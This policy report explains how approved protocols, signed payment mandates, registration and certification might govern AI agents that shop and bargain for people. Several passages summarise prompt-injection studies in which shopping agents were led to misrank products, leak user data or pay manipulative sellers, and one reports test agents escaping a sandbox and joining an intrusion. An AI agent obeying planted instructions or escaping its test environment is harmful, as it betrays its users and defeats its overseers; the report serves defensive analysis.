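# Requiring AI agents to use approved transaction protocols and platforms, and to disclose information to other agents and monitors

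## What the restriction is and why it is proposed

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions for someone. It can search for a product, question a seller, agree a price and pay. Some now deal with other agents on the other side of a sale. One policy response would let agents transact only through approved protocols or platforms, and require them to disclose certain facts to the parties they deal with and keep records for a supervisor. No country yet has the whole policy in force, but parts of it exist in bills, online marketplaces' terms of use, and technical standards published by companies.

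### Who and what takes part in a deal

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an AI agent runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, divides this loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, the software around it carries out an action, and the outcome goes back to the model before the next round. The owner of an agent that makes purchases gives it a goal and some limits instead of a script, and the agent works out the rest as it runs. This makes the agent useful, but it also makes it hard to guarantee what the agent will do.

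The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the counterparty is the person, firm or other agent it deals with. A protocol is a shared set of message formats and checks that parties follow when they deal with each other. Any two parties can use one between themselves, as firms do with a standard contract form. A platform is a service where others meet and transact, run by one operator who can exclude them. Platforms and protocols often go together, since the operator can require users to follow a protocol.

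Suppose a traveller authorises an agent to spend up to £200 on a flight, and the airline's sales agent would accept £150. Neither agent knows the other's limit. If the flight is worth £200 to the traveller, any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no sale. The agents are therefore bargaining over £50, and an agent that reveals its limit will probably lose most of that £50. The traveller also needs to know that the seller acts for the airline and not for a fraudster, and the airline needs to know that a real customer authorised the purchase and cannot disown it the next day. Both need to mean the same thing by "flexible ticket", and somebody has to resolve the problem if the booking is wrong.

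This example is slightly ahead of ordinary practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, the commercial negotiating agents they found mostly dealt with people. Pactum's agents, for instance, bargain with human suppliers on Walmart's behalf. Deals between agents do exist. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a classified-ads marketplace for a week among employees in its San Francisco office, with AI agents representing both buyers and sellers.

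AI agents still do little shopping and are not yet very good at it. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets, a commercial version of the £200 ceiling.

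Growth is fast from this low base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the company's own network of online merchants, puts agent orders in the week of Black Friday at 197 times the level of the previous year's peak season. Only 20% of those orders used a commerce protocol at checkout. A rule confining agents to approved protocols would have blocked most agent purchases on that network, unless the agents had switched to an approved protocol.

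### The five parts of the arrangement

Applied to the flight, the full restriction would work like this:

- There is an approved channel. The traveller's agent may buy only through a protocol or platform that some authority has accepted, and the channel fixes what counts as a valid offer, acceptance and payment.
- Someone approves the agents. A regulator, a certifier or the platform decides which agents, or which companies supplying them, may use the channel. A lighter version is registration, meaning entry on an official list, with or without prior checks.
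- The channel shuts out the rest. If the traveller's agent cannot show approval, the airline's agent declines to deal with it, or the platform blocks it before the two ever meet.
- The agents disclose certain facts. The traveller's agent might have to state that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a real customer, and that the customer can pay. A duty that reached as far as the £200 limit would hand the airline most of the £50.
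- Somebody monitors. A platform, auditor or regulator keeps or inspects records, so that it can establish afterwards who offered what, and can notice patterns across thousands of sales that no single traveller would see.

These parts can be adopted separately, and people disagree about which are desirable. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) defends a general right of users to reach online services through agents they have authorised, and would make platforms justify any restriction by citing concrete or reasonably expected harms. It would also require agents to disclose their principals and their purpose. One can therefore support disclosure while opposing generally restricting agents' access. But disclosure rules depend on exclusion for enforcement, because an agent that declines to identify itself loses nothing unless counterparties refuse to deal with it.

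### How strict the restriction can be

The mildest form of the arrangement is a voluntary standard. One example is A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 in March 2026. The traveller's agent breaks no rule if it does not use A2A, but it may find fewer sellers that can read its messages.

A platform can go further and make the standard a condition of entry. The traveller's agent can still buy elsewhere, so the effect of this condition depends on the platform's share of the market. If every cheap fare is sold there, the condition constrains the traveller almost as much as a law would.

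A legal safe harbour gives a firm some protection if things go wrong while it is using the approved channel, but leaves other channels lawful. For example, the airline might escape liability for a sale to an agent that a criminal had hijacked, provided that it made the usual checks. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a bill introduced in the US Senate, is similar in one respect, because certification would create a presumption that an agent had met its duties, which contrary evidence could overturn.

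The strictest form of the restriction is a legal requirement that makes dealing outside the approved channel an offence or a ground for penalties. Most existing proposals do not go that far. Warner's bill would require providers to register before their agents use the access interfaces of very large platforms. This requirement would not apply to commerce in general. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, China's first policy on agents discusses research into registration platforms and digital identities.

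### Why training the agents is not enough

Most work on making AI agents safe focuses on the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that this work leaves out how agents with different makers and owners will deal with one another.

Even if both agents in the flight sale are well trained, their training doesn't let either one know who the other is acting for, what its owner authorised, or who pays if the ticket is wrong. It also does nothing about other agents whose developers skipped such training. Chan and colleagues compare the problem to road safety, where driver training improves each driver but the roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They regard the two approaches as complementary, which seems fair, since traffic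 lights are not much use if drivers cannot drive.

Two agents can fail jointly even if each is competent. Reid and colleagues describe a correctly formatted message with a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" that the sender's firm and the receiver's firm define differently. Each agent acts properly on its own reading, and neither raises an alarm. More training for either agent would not obviously help, because the firms have not agreed on what the field means.

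Chan and colleagues want technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents to fill the gap, and they name three functions for them.

Attributing actions means linking what an agent does, and relevant facts about it, to an identifiable agent, user or firm. The traveller's agent could carry an identifier linked to a legal person, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper, along with certified claims about which tools the agent can use or how much it may do without asking. The airline would not need to learn the traveller's name, because an intermediary could hold it and release it only in a dispute.

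Shaping interactions covers how agents deal with others. Separate channels for agents and people would let the airline close the agents' channel during an attack and keep selling tickets to people. An oversight layer could stop the purchase until the traveller confirms it. Commitment devices such as escrow, where a third party holds the money until the seller delivers, would let agents rely on promises from strangers.

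The last function is detecting and remedying harm. Counterparties could report incidents, which matters most for agents running on private computers that no company monitors. Some sales could also be reversible. For example, the two sides might agree that a booking is void if an independent check finds that one agent tampered with the other. Reversibility has drawbacks, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Sellers dislike sales that may be reversed, and users who can always reverse a purchase have less reason to supervise their agents.

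These arguments support building the infrastructure, but they do not by themselves justify forbidding agents to work without it, and Chan and colleagues do not argue for that. The main argument for a requirement is that voluntary use would leave gaps. An identifier helps only if counterparties recognise it, and a monitor on a channel built for agents misses what they do through other channels. The owners of the agents that most need watching also have the least reason to volunteer. Another argument, which Chan and colleagues do make, is that limiting whom an agent can deal with limits the damage it can do, however its developer trained it.

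The spread of HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, gives some reason to doubt that a mandate is necessary. Browser warnings about sites without HTTPS helped it spread, and Reid and colleagues credit its near-universal use to Let's Encrypt, a free and automated issuer of the certificates that websites need. They also find that agents have no comparable issuer, and that no single party has the standing or funding to set one up. This seems to support funding an issuer at least as much as it supports a mandate.

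### From open dealing to shared rules

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers, according to the least common governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an airline's pricing agent might pass a fare to the airline's booking agent. If the fare is wrong, the airline can inspect both agents and switch either off.

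Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or a platform sets for them. Each organisation controls only its own agents, but the rules can settle what "authorised" means, which message formats to use, how long a buyer has to cancel and who decides disputes.

In open environments, agents interact without shared rules or anyone to vouch for the other side. Reid and colleagues advise organisations in these environments to treat every counterparty as potentially hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first.

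The flight sale comes under federated governance if the traveller's agent logs in as a known customer who has accepted the airline's terms and can be expected to keep them. If the agent is unidentified, the same purchase belongs to the open environment, where an agent that cheats can come back under another name and no authority has the standing to issue identities to everyone or to order a shutdown.

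Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides some evidence of what such a population looks like. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could identify only about 17,000 human principals. A separate assessment of the site counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to follow. An airline that quoted fares to visitors like these would have little idea how many customers it was dealing with. Moltbook is not a market, though, and sellers who take payment learn something about their buyers from the payment alone.

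The restriction is meant to move dealings from the open environment into federated governance. The approved channel supplies common rules, approval and exclusion determine whom the rules bind, and disclosure and monitoring provide some of the knowledge that a single owner would already have. How far dealings move depends on how strict the restriction is. A voluntary standard keeps them in the open environment, and Reid and colleagues treat it as a way to raise minimum standards there for those who join, while everyone else carries on as before. A platform's entry condition creates federated governance within that platform. A safe harbour gives firms a reason to join federated governance but still lets them operate outside it. Only a legal requirement is meant to cover everyone. It would also take a decision away from firms, which in this scheme enter the open environment by choosing to deploy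 their agents there.

Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the federated tier they describe is not especially safe. Agents there can still bluff about their bargaining position, sellers' agents can settle on high prices without communicating, and a counterparty can send an agent a link that takes it off the governed channel. Approving agents one at a time does not solve these problems, because individually safe agents can still form an unsafe system. An agent can also decline to declare itself and use the interface meant for people, so Reid and colleagues consider disclosure unenforceable in practice. Moving to shared rules gives someone the standing to act on such failures but does not prevent them.

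The main worry is that whoever controls the approved channel could use it to dominate the market. An airline, marketplace or agent developer with that control could turn away rivals' agents or set terms that only its own agents can meet. Chan and colleagues note that a dominant firm might gain from an identity system that fails to recognise its competitors' agents.

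## How a transaction protocol constrains what an agent can do

A protocol constrains an agent by giving the other parties to a deal grounds to refuse it. The traveller's agent can still try to buy a £230 ticket when its limit is £200, but the purchase fails because the company holding the traveller's card details compares the price with the limit and refuses to release the money. An approved channel therefore constrains an agent only to the extent that other parties check its transactions and are willing to lose a sale when a check fails.

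Most of these checks use digital signatures. A program generates a pair of long numbers, called keys, for the signer, who keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign a document, software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes completely if a single character changes, and combines it with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can then test whether the signature fits the document. If it does, the holder of the secret key signed the text and nobody has altered it since. The test does not reveal who holds the key, so a trusted list must link keys to names. It also cannot show that the text is true or sensible.

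Suppose the fare is £230 on Monday evening, and the traveller wants the agent to buy one ticket if the price falls to £200 or less within 24 hours. Four protocols can each cover part of this purchase. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A2A carries messages between agents. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) carries proof of what the traveller has authorised. A card network's scheme, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, lets the airline recognise the agent contacting it.

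### Finding the airline and proving who is calling

The agent starts with its own tools, perhaps a fare-search service and the traveller's calendar, which it reaches through MCP. The version of MCP released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires web requests that call a tool to name it in a header, which network software can read without opening the rest of the message. An employer could use this header to let its agents search for fares but block them from buying tickets.

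A tool can also pause for confirmation. Its server responds with a question, and the agent's software resends the request with the answer attached. The database company Supabase wants to use this to have users confirm costs and deletions. But the answer comes through the same software that made the request, so the server can't verify that the software asked a person.

Earlier versions of MCP let any program register itself with a server. South (2025) objected in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The July release still supports automatic registration but marks it for removal. The release also requires the agent's software to check which authority issued an authorisation code before using it. This closes a loophole that let one authority pose as another.

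Next, the agent has to find a seller. Under A2A, the airline's sales agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) lists signed cards among the additions in version 1.0. If a card's signature fails verification, the traveller's agent should go elsewhere, because a fraudster may have made the card in the airline's name.

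Once the two agents are in contact, A2A gives their conversation a fixed structure. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) explains that each message states its type in a machine-readable field, and that each task moves through defined states, including one for work that needs a person's authorisation. Ordinary software can then route a message or hold a task without a language model having to infer what the sender meant. A2A covers only the exchange between the agents. Agentic AI Foundation notes that it does not describe what an agent calls inside its own process, such as a pricing system that the airline's agent might consult before it quotes £230.

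The airline wants to know that its visitor is a genuine shopping agent and not a scraper or a fraudster. Under Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a Visa-approved agent signs its requests, and the merchant tests the signature with the agent's public key. The merchant can leave this work to Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, set out the checks Cloudflare makes:

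- It confirms that the request carries a signature, and looks up the agent's public key in a directory that Visa hosts.
- It confirms that the signature is still in date. In the published example, a signature lasts one hour.
- It confirms that nobody has recently used the same one-time number, because a thief could otherwise record a valid request and send it again.
- It reads a tag showing whether the agent has come to browse or to pay.
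- It rebuilds the signed text and tests the signature against the key.

Cloudflare can reject a request with an expired or reused signature. It planned a setting that would let agents that pass these checks through a website's other bot defences. Mastercard's Agent Pay builds on the same signing method and has its own directory.

Passing these checks shows that the agent is on Visa's list and that nobody has altered or replayed its request, but not what the traveller agreed to pay.

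### The traveller's signed permission

AP2 was designed to supply that proof. In its simpler mode, the traveller sees the final ticket and price and approves them. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced version 0.2, which added payments made while the customer is absent. In this mode, the traveller signs a set of limits, called an open mandate, in advance. The agent later signs a closed mandate for one purchase, which must fall within those limits. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

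The agent drafts the open mandate and may have misunderstood the traveller. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore requires the traveller to approve the draft on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code, not a language model. If the draft is wrong, the traveller can refuse to sign, and the agent gets no authority to spend. This safeguard does little for a traveller who approves the draft without reading it.

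The permission has two parts. The airline receives the checkout mandate, which can restrict the agent to certain sellers and items. The companies handling the money receive the payment mandate. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits this mandate can set, including a range of amounts, a permitted payee and a permitted card. The £200 ceiling belongs in the payment mandate, so the airline does not see it while the two agents bargain. This separation is weaker if the airline is also the payment provider, which AP2 allows. Even then, the agent presents the payment mandate after the airline has signed its price, so the airline learns the limit too late to use it in this sale, though perhaps it could use it in the next one.

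The 24-hour deadline goes into the mandate as an expiry time, and AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. The mandate also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the matching private key.

A limit of "one ticket" is harder to enforce than a limit of "at most £200". AP2 forbids the agent to present a second open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the first attempt, and AP2's *Flow Examples* explains a similar rule as a guard against double spending. But these rules depend on the agent following them, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. If a faulty agent approached two airlines at once, each could see what looked like a valid permission. A payment provider is better placed to notice the duplication if it receives both requests.

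AP2 accepts a signature made with the traveller's own credential or one from an agent provider on a trusted list. If the provider signs, the airline relies on it to report honestly that the traveller consented, and somebody has to decide which providers belong on the list.

### The offer, the payment and the receipt

Suppose the fare drops to £180 overnight. The airline commits to fulfil the order by signing a checkout document containing the flight, price and conditions. The agent hashes this document, puts the hash in the closed mandates and signs them. For purchases under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion standard that covers checkouts, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) also requires the checkout mandate to include the airline's signature, so that the buyer's signature covers the seller's. If the airline later says that the ticket cost £210, the traveller can produce the airline's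 signature on the £180 price.

The airline checks the checkout mandate before completing the sale. It verifies the signatures, checks that the hash matches the document it issued, and tests the purchase against each limit it has received. If any check fails, it must return a receipt stating the error. If the airline is unsure whether it can meet the request, it can also require the traveller to come back and confirm.

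The payment provider (the "credential provider" in AP2) separately checks the payment mandate. At £180 the purchase is within the range, so the provider releases a payment credential that the airline can use to collect the money. At £230 the provider would return an error and release nothing. The airline's payment processor must then verify that the credential covers this checkout, so that the airline cannot use it for a different sale. The bank that issued the card can still ask the traveller for extra confirmation, as it can with online card payments today.

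AP2 requires ordinary code to make these checks, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model to handle its messages. This protects against agents being persuaded. A sales agent might convince the traveller's agent that £230 is a bargain, but the code would still find that the price is above £200.

The sale produces a checkout receipt and a payment receipt, each containing the hash of the corresponding mandate. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes and establish what each party saw. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these records, how they should resolve the dispute, or who bears the loss. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a law firm's analysis by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, notes that courts and regulators have not yet tested such a trail. It adds that Regulation E, a US rule on electronic transfers, leaves open what happens if an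 agent violates the consumer's instructions.

Signatures also cannot establish what a word such as "flexible" means. AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to the surrounding commerce protocol, so any shared definition must come from that protocol.

Version 0.2 also leaves out purchases in which the traveller's agent hands the job to another agent, such as a flight specialist. South warns that such chains lack a clear way to narrow authority at each step. An agent allowed to spend £200 on a flight should be able to pass on permission to spend £150 on one route, and the receiving agent should be unable to widen that permission.

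### Cancelling a permission

Suppose the traveller cancels the trip at midnight, before the fare drops. The open mandate still has most of its 24 hours left, and cancelling the trip does not invalidate its signature. An airline that checks only the signature, the limits and the expiry time would accept the mandate.

Someone has to check a live record to stop the purchase. The payment provider is the obvious candidate, because the agent needs a payment credential from it to complete the sale. If the traveller contacts the provider before it issues a credential, the provider can refuse to issue one.

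Visa could also remove the agent's key from its directory. That makes sense if the agent has been hijacked, but not if a customer has just cancelled a trip, because it would stop the agent's purchases for every customer who relies on that key. The removal might not take effect immediately, since Cloudflare keeps copies of keys it has already fetched.

An expiry time is more dependable because it needs no live record. But long tasks can outlast short permissions, and each renewal means another request to the user. South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. A traveller who has to renew a permission every ten minutes may start clicking without reading, but making the permission last a month would expose the traveller to mistakes for that whole time.

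EMVCo, the technical body that manages specifications for card payments, has drafted another option. According to PYMNTS, companies involved in a purchase would use EMVCo's proposed Intent Services to register, retrieve and manage the consumer's authorisation before, during and after the transaction. If the final design lets consumers withdraw an authorisation there, every company in the chain could see the cancellation, but every purchase would also depend on the shared record.

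### Versions and governance in late 2026

The protocols are still changing quickly. The July release of MCP removed the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier versions relied on, so some developers had to rewrite their software. MCP's maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. AP2 puts a version number in each type of mandate and requires software to match it exactly, so that an old program does not misread a new permission.

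Some of these protocols have also changed owners. In August 2026, A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also covers MCP. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a FIDO working group will develop AP2 further alongside Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording what users authorised. Visa still controls the list of agents in its scheme.

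Meta and Sierra are leading work on a competing Personal Agent Protocol, which クラウド Watch's *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか MetaとSierraが主導する「Personal Agent Protocol」* (2026) describes as a possible favourite in a crowded field. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. Some of the companies involved seem to agree. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on their effort to make existing schemes work together.

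This makes it awkward to write any of these protocols into law. A rule that named AP2 version 0.2 would soon refer to an outdated document, but if the rule left out the version, the FIDO Alliance could change what the law requires by revising the standard.

### Bad purchases that pass every check

Suppose the agent pays £195 for a ticket with a ten-hour layover when a direct flight was available for £160. The agent is on Visa's list, the traveller signed the limits, and the airline's offer is unaltered, so every check passes. The traveller could have prevented this purchase by adding a limit on layovers, if the protocol supports one, but nobody can list in advance every way a ticket might be bad.

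An agent can also make a bad purchase because somebody has misled it. Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this on a working AP2 shopping agent they built with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used prompt injection, planting text that a model mistakes for instructions. With simple prompts, one attack reliably changed how the agent ranked products, and another reliably extracted sensitive user data.

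Neither attack required breaking a signature. When the ranking attack succeeds, the traveller can end up approving a real product from a real seller at the stated price, with no sign that the agent passed over a better one. The study covers one implementation, built on a 2025 model, before AP2 reached version 0.2. A newer model would probably resist more of these attacks. But the ranking attack targets the agent's judgement, which AP2 does not check, so a new version of AP2 might not help.

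Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to study how agents choose among many competing sellers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). Customers' agents search for businesses, question them, receive offers and pay. In the main experiments, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents over purchases such as restaurant meals and home repairs. The researchers scored the results by consumer welfare, roughly the value of what customers received minus what they paid.

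The best models came close to the optimal score, but only when the search tool gave them ideal results. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also favoured the first offer they received so strongly that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customer agents, with tactics from invented credentials to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them. GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses under prompt injection.

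All of these models are more than a year old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents. But agents failed often in Visa's recent shopping trial, so the underlying weakness may remain. Perfect identity checks would still have allowed these purchases, because the manipulative businesses could have been properly registered and the customers' agents did choose them.

A protocol could counter agents' preference for first offers by having the marketplace collect offers for a minute and deliver them together in random order, so that replying quickly would no longer give a business an advantage. The agents themselves would not need to change. This would not help an agent that believes invented credentials, but the marketplace could also require sellers to back claims about credentials with signed statements from whoever awarded them.

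### Accepting the other side's terms

Even when both agents prove who they are, neither has shown that it accepts the other's terms of service. Kadaboina (2026) argues in *Anumati* that A2A and MCP both leave this gap. Authentication can establish that an agent may use a data-analysis service, but not whether it may keep the results, combine them with other customers' data or pass them to a third agent. In the flight sale, the signed checkout would cover the price and the fare conditions, but the airline might also forbid visiting agents to store or resell its fares.

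This matters to the traveller because, under a US model law on electronic transactions, a contract formed by an electronic agent can bind the person it acts for, even if that person does not know about it. When terms change, a website can make a human customer accept the new ones at the next login, but Kadaboina finds no equivalent step in A2A or MCP. An agent could therefore keep buying under terms that the airline replaced months ago.

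Kadaboina once built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. The median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records showed that people had clicked, but not whether they had understood the terms or kept to them. Kadaboina calls such records proof of acceptance, and proposes that agents provide proof of adherence by recording, for each action, which clause they considered and what they decided.

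The proposal extends A2A and MCP without changing their core specifications. The airline would publish its terms as numbered, machine-readable clauses. Before using the service, the traveller's agent would have to state whether it understood each clause and whether it disputed it. If it disputed the clause on storing fares, the airline could block the functions that clause governs and leave the others open. The agent would then log its reasoning before each action. It would have to go through the terms again whenever the terms or its own model, tools or settings changed, since a new model might interpret the same clause differently.

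Kadaboina tested the idea with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The terms of a data-analysis service prohibited combining data to profile individuals' behaviour. The calling agent accepted the terms and then attempted one analysis for behavioural profiling and another for general statistics. The system blocked the profiling analysis and allowed the statistical one. Validating the records took well under a millisecond, excluding network traffic and signature verification, compared with 20 to 100 milliseconds for a typical call between agents over the internet. An automated check of the design, using a model limited to a few changes of terms and settings, found no sequence of events in which an agent used a service without first consenting.

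These tests show that keeping the records adds little overhead and that the rules are consistent when agents follow them, but not that an agent's records are honest. The agent itself reports whether it understood a clause, what model it runs on and why it acted, and Kadaboina acknowledges that a malicious agent could record its acceptance of a prohibition and then violate it. Kadaboina argues that such a record is still better than none, because an agent that acknowledged a rule before breaking it has demonstrably acted in bad faith. That seems right where a court can reach the person or company behind the agent. But even an honest agent's stated reasoning may not be what led to its action, so calling the log "proof of adherence" overstates what it can establish.

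In a stricter mode, the service evaluates each proposed action and can refuse it. The airline then doesn't have to rely on the agent choosing to comply, but it may still have to rely on what the agent says it intends to do. The service would approve an agent's request to view fares for one traveller even if the agent then sold the fare data to a competitor. Kadaboina expects the first deployments to be inside closed business systems, where both agents operate under the same organisation's rules. The current design gives less assurance to strangers trading on an open network, who need it more.

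## Who approves agents and protocols

Several of the checks on the flight purchase rely on a list, such as Visa's directory of agents or AP2's list of trusted agent providers. Companies currently keep these lists for their own schemes. A law confining agents to approved channels would need to specify who decides on approval for everyone else, and what an agent has to show to be approved.

A government agency could register agents or the companies that supply them. Independent bodies could test agents and issue certificates, as laboratories do for electrical appliances. Or a technical body could publish a standard that is voluntary at first but becomes compulsory once a regulation, a contract or a platform's entry terms refer to it. The AI AGENT Act, the US Senate bill that would open large platforms to outside agents, draws on all three approaches. China's first policy on agents relies more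 on standards and on the regulators of particular industries.

### A register of agent providers

Senator Mark Warner (2026) published a draft of the bill for comment on 29 June. On 21 July he introduced it as S. 5051, with no co-sponsors, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the bill as pending there and likely to change. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

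Someone could reintroduce the bill, as Warner has done with related proposals. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces its approach to a 2019 bill that would have made large social media platforms work with competing services. Congress passed neither that bill nor a later version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025), which was co-sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

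Under Warner's June draft, a company that offers shopping agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, before its agents use a large platform's interface. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The rule would cover the traveller's agent if it bought the ticket through a marketplace of that size, but not if it used a small airline's own website.

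The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, or declaring that they meet the terms. The FTC or a recognised certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not make clear whether the agent can start buying in the meantime. If it can, a dishonest provider gets up to six months of access based only on its own declaration. If not, a new company with a finished product could go six months without customers on the largest platforms.

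Senator Mark Warner's own *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* leans towards checking in advance. It refers to "pre-vetting" and says that registration would keep out malicious apps posing as helpful ones, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", the app associated with Cambridge Analytica. But self-attestation alone would not stop an app like that, because its developer could make a false declaration. The FTC would then have a name and a false statement to act on, which would help more after the harm than before it.

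The draft also does not specify what the evaluation must cover or what happens to a provider that fails it. Presumably the evaluator would look at the duties the draft places on agents. Agents must protect the user's data, avoid benefiting themselves at the user's expense, keep to the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract or consent form can waive these duties.

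### Losing registration

The FTC could deregister a provider that breaks these duties or offers an agent that does. Read literally, this lets the FTC remove a provider after one violation. But another part of the draft attributes an agent's violations to its provider when they form a "pattern or practice", and Warner's section-by-section summary refers to repeat violations. The FTC would have to set the threshold when it writes the procedures.

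The threshold matters because almost every provider would break the duties sometimes. An agent that books the wrong ticket has acted against its user's directions, and agents failed often in Visa's trial. If a single bad booking were enough, the FTC could remove nearly any provider. Requiring the FTC to show a pattern of violations would limit that power, but it would also leave a harmful agent in business longer.

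Deregistration also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Registration belongs to the provider, so removing it would cut off all of that provider's agents from large platforms, including the one about to buy the traveller's ticket. The FTC might want a way to suspend a single agent, but the draft does not provide one.

Senator Mark Warner cited a recent attack when presenting the bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment in July 2026, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack is weak support for a register of shopping agents, because OpenAI was still testing the agents, no consumer had authorised them, and OpenAI could register without difficulty. A companion bill described in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) addresses the attack more directly,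 since it would require a secure environment for testing advanced models before deployment.

### What a certificate is worth

The June draft lets the FTC recognise independent certifiers. A certifier would publish standards at least as demanding as the draft's duties and reassess agents periodically. It could also evaluate registrations in place of the FTC, so a private body might do most of the checking.

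A certificate in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complies. If the FTC accused a certified provider of steering travellers to airlines that pay it commission, for example, the FTC would have to assume the provider had acted properly unless it could produce evidence to the contrary. A US agency normally has to prove its accusations anyway, so the presumption may not change much in such a case. It could matter more in deregistration, where the FTC designs the procedure itself.

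The presumption covers only the duties in the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if an authenticated agent buys something without authority. An airline could sell a ticket to a registered and certified agent and still face a dispute over whether the traveller had bought it.

Goodman doubts that certifiers could yet tell whether an agent was loyal, because they would need reliable records of what it did and why. A model can write out its reasoning, but Goodman notes that such explanations are not yet dependable. When several agents interact, Goodman adds, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible. Goodman saw the publication of a discussion draft as a tacit admission of these gaps. Warner introduced the bill eight days later.

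The agent that chose the ticket with the ten-hour layover might have wrongly inferred that the traveller preferred that airline, or it might have favoured an airline that paid its provider. Goodman warns that an honest but mistaken inference can be difficult to distinguish from self-dealing. Warner's section-by-section summary suggests that providers might earn money from affiliate links, provided that they do not put their own interests above the user's. A certifier would then have to work out whether a commission had changed the agent's choice, which is harder than checking whether one was paid.

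One way to test whether commissions influence an agent is to run the same purchase many times, with and without a commission on the worse ticket, and compare how often the agent picks that ticket. The tester doesn't have to trust the agent's explanation of its choices. But this kind of test can miss rare violations. An agent that breaks the rules in 1% of purchases would still pass 300 independent tests about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and over a million purchases a year it would make about 10,000 bad ones. Real customers may also ask for things the tester did not think of.

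Goodman does not conclude that the law should wait, since governments can help improve auditing methods and a legal demand for certificates would give companies a reason to develop better ones. This argument is stronger for a certificate that earns some legal benefit than for one that every agent needs before it can trade. A poor test gives some providers undeserved protection when the certificate is optional, and it also shuts out good agents when the certificate is mandatory.

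### Passing the job on, or running the agent at home

Suppose the traveller's agent wants to hand the search to a flight specialist run by another company. The June draft allows this only if the traveller has given express, specific and revocable permission, and if the specialist has the same duties to the same extent. Without this rule, a provider could avoid its duty of loyalty by passing purchases to a subcontractor that takes commissions.

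It is less clear how the specialist would come under those duties. The draft covers agents that a user has authorised to deal with a large platform. A specialist that only compares fares might never contact one, so it might fall outside the definition. The first provider would then probably have to impose the duties by contract. If the specialist broke them, the FTC might be able to act only against the provider that chose it.

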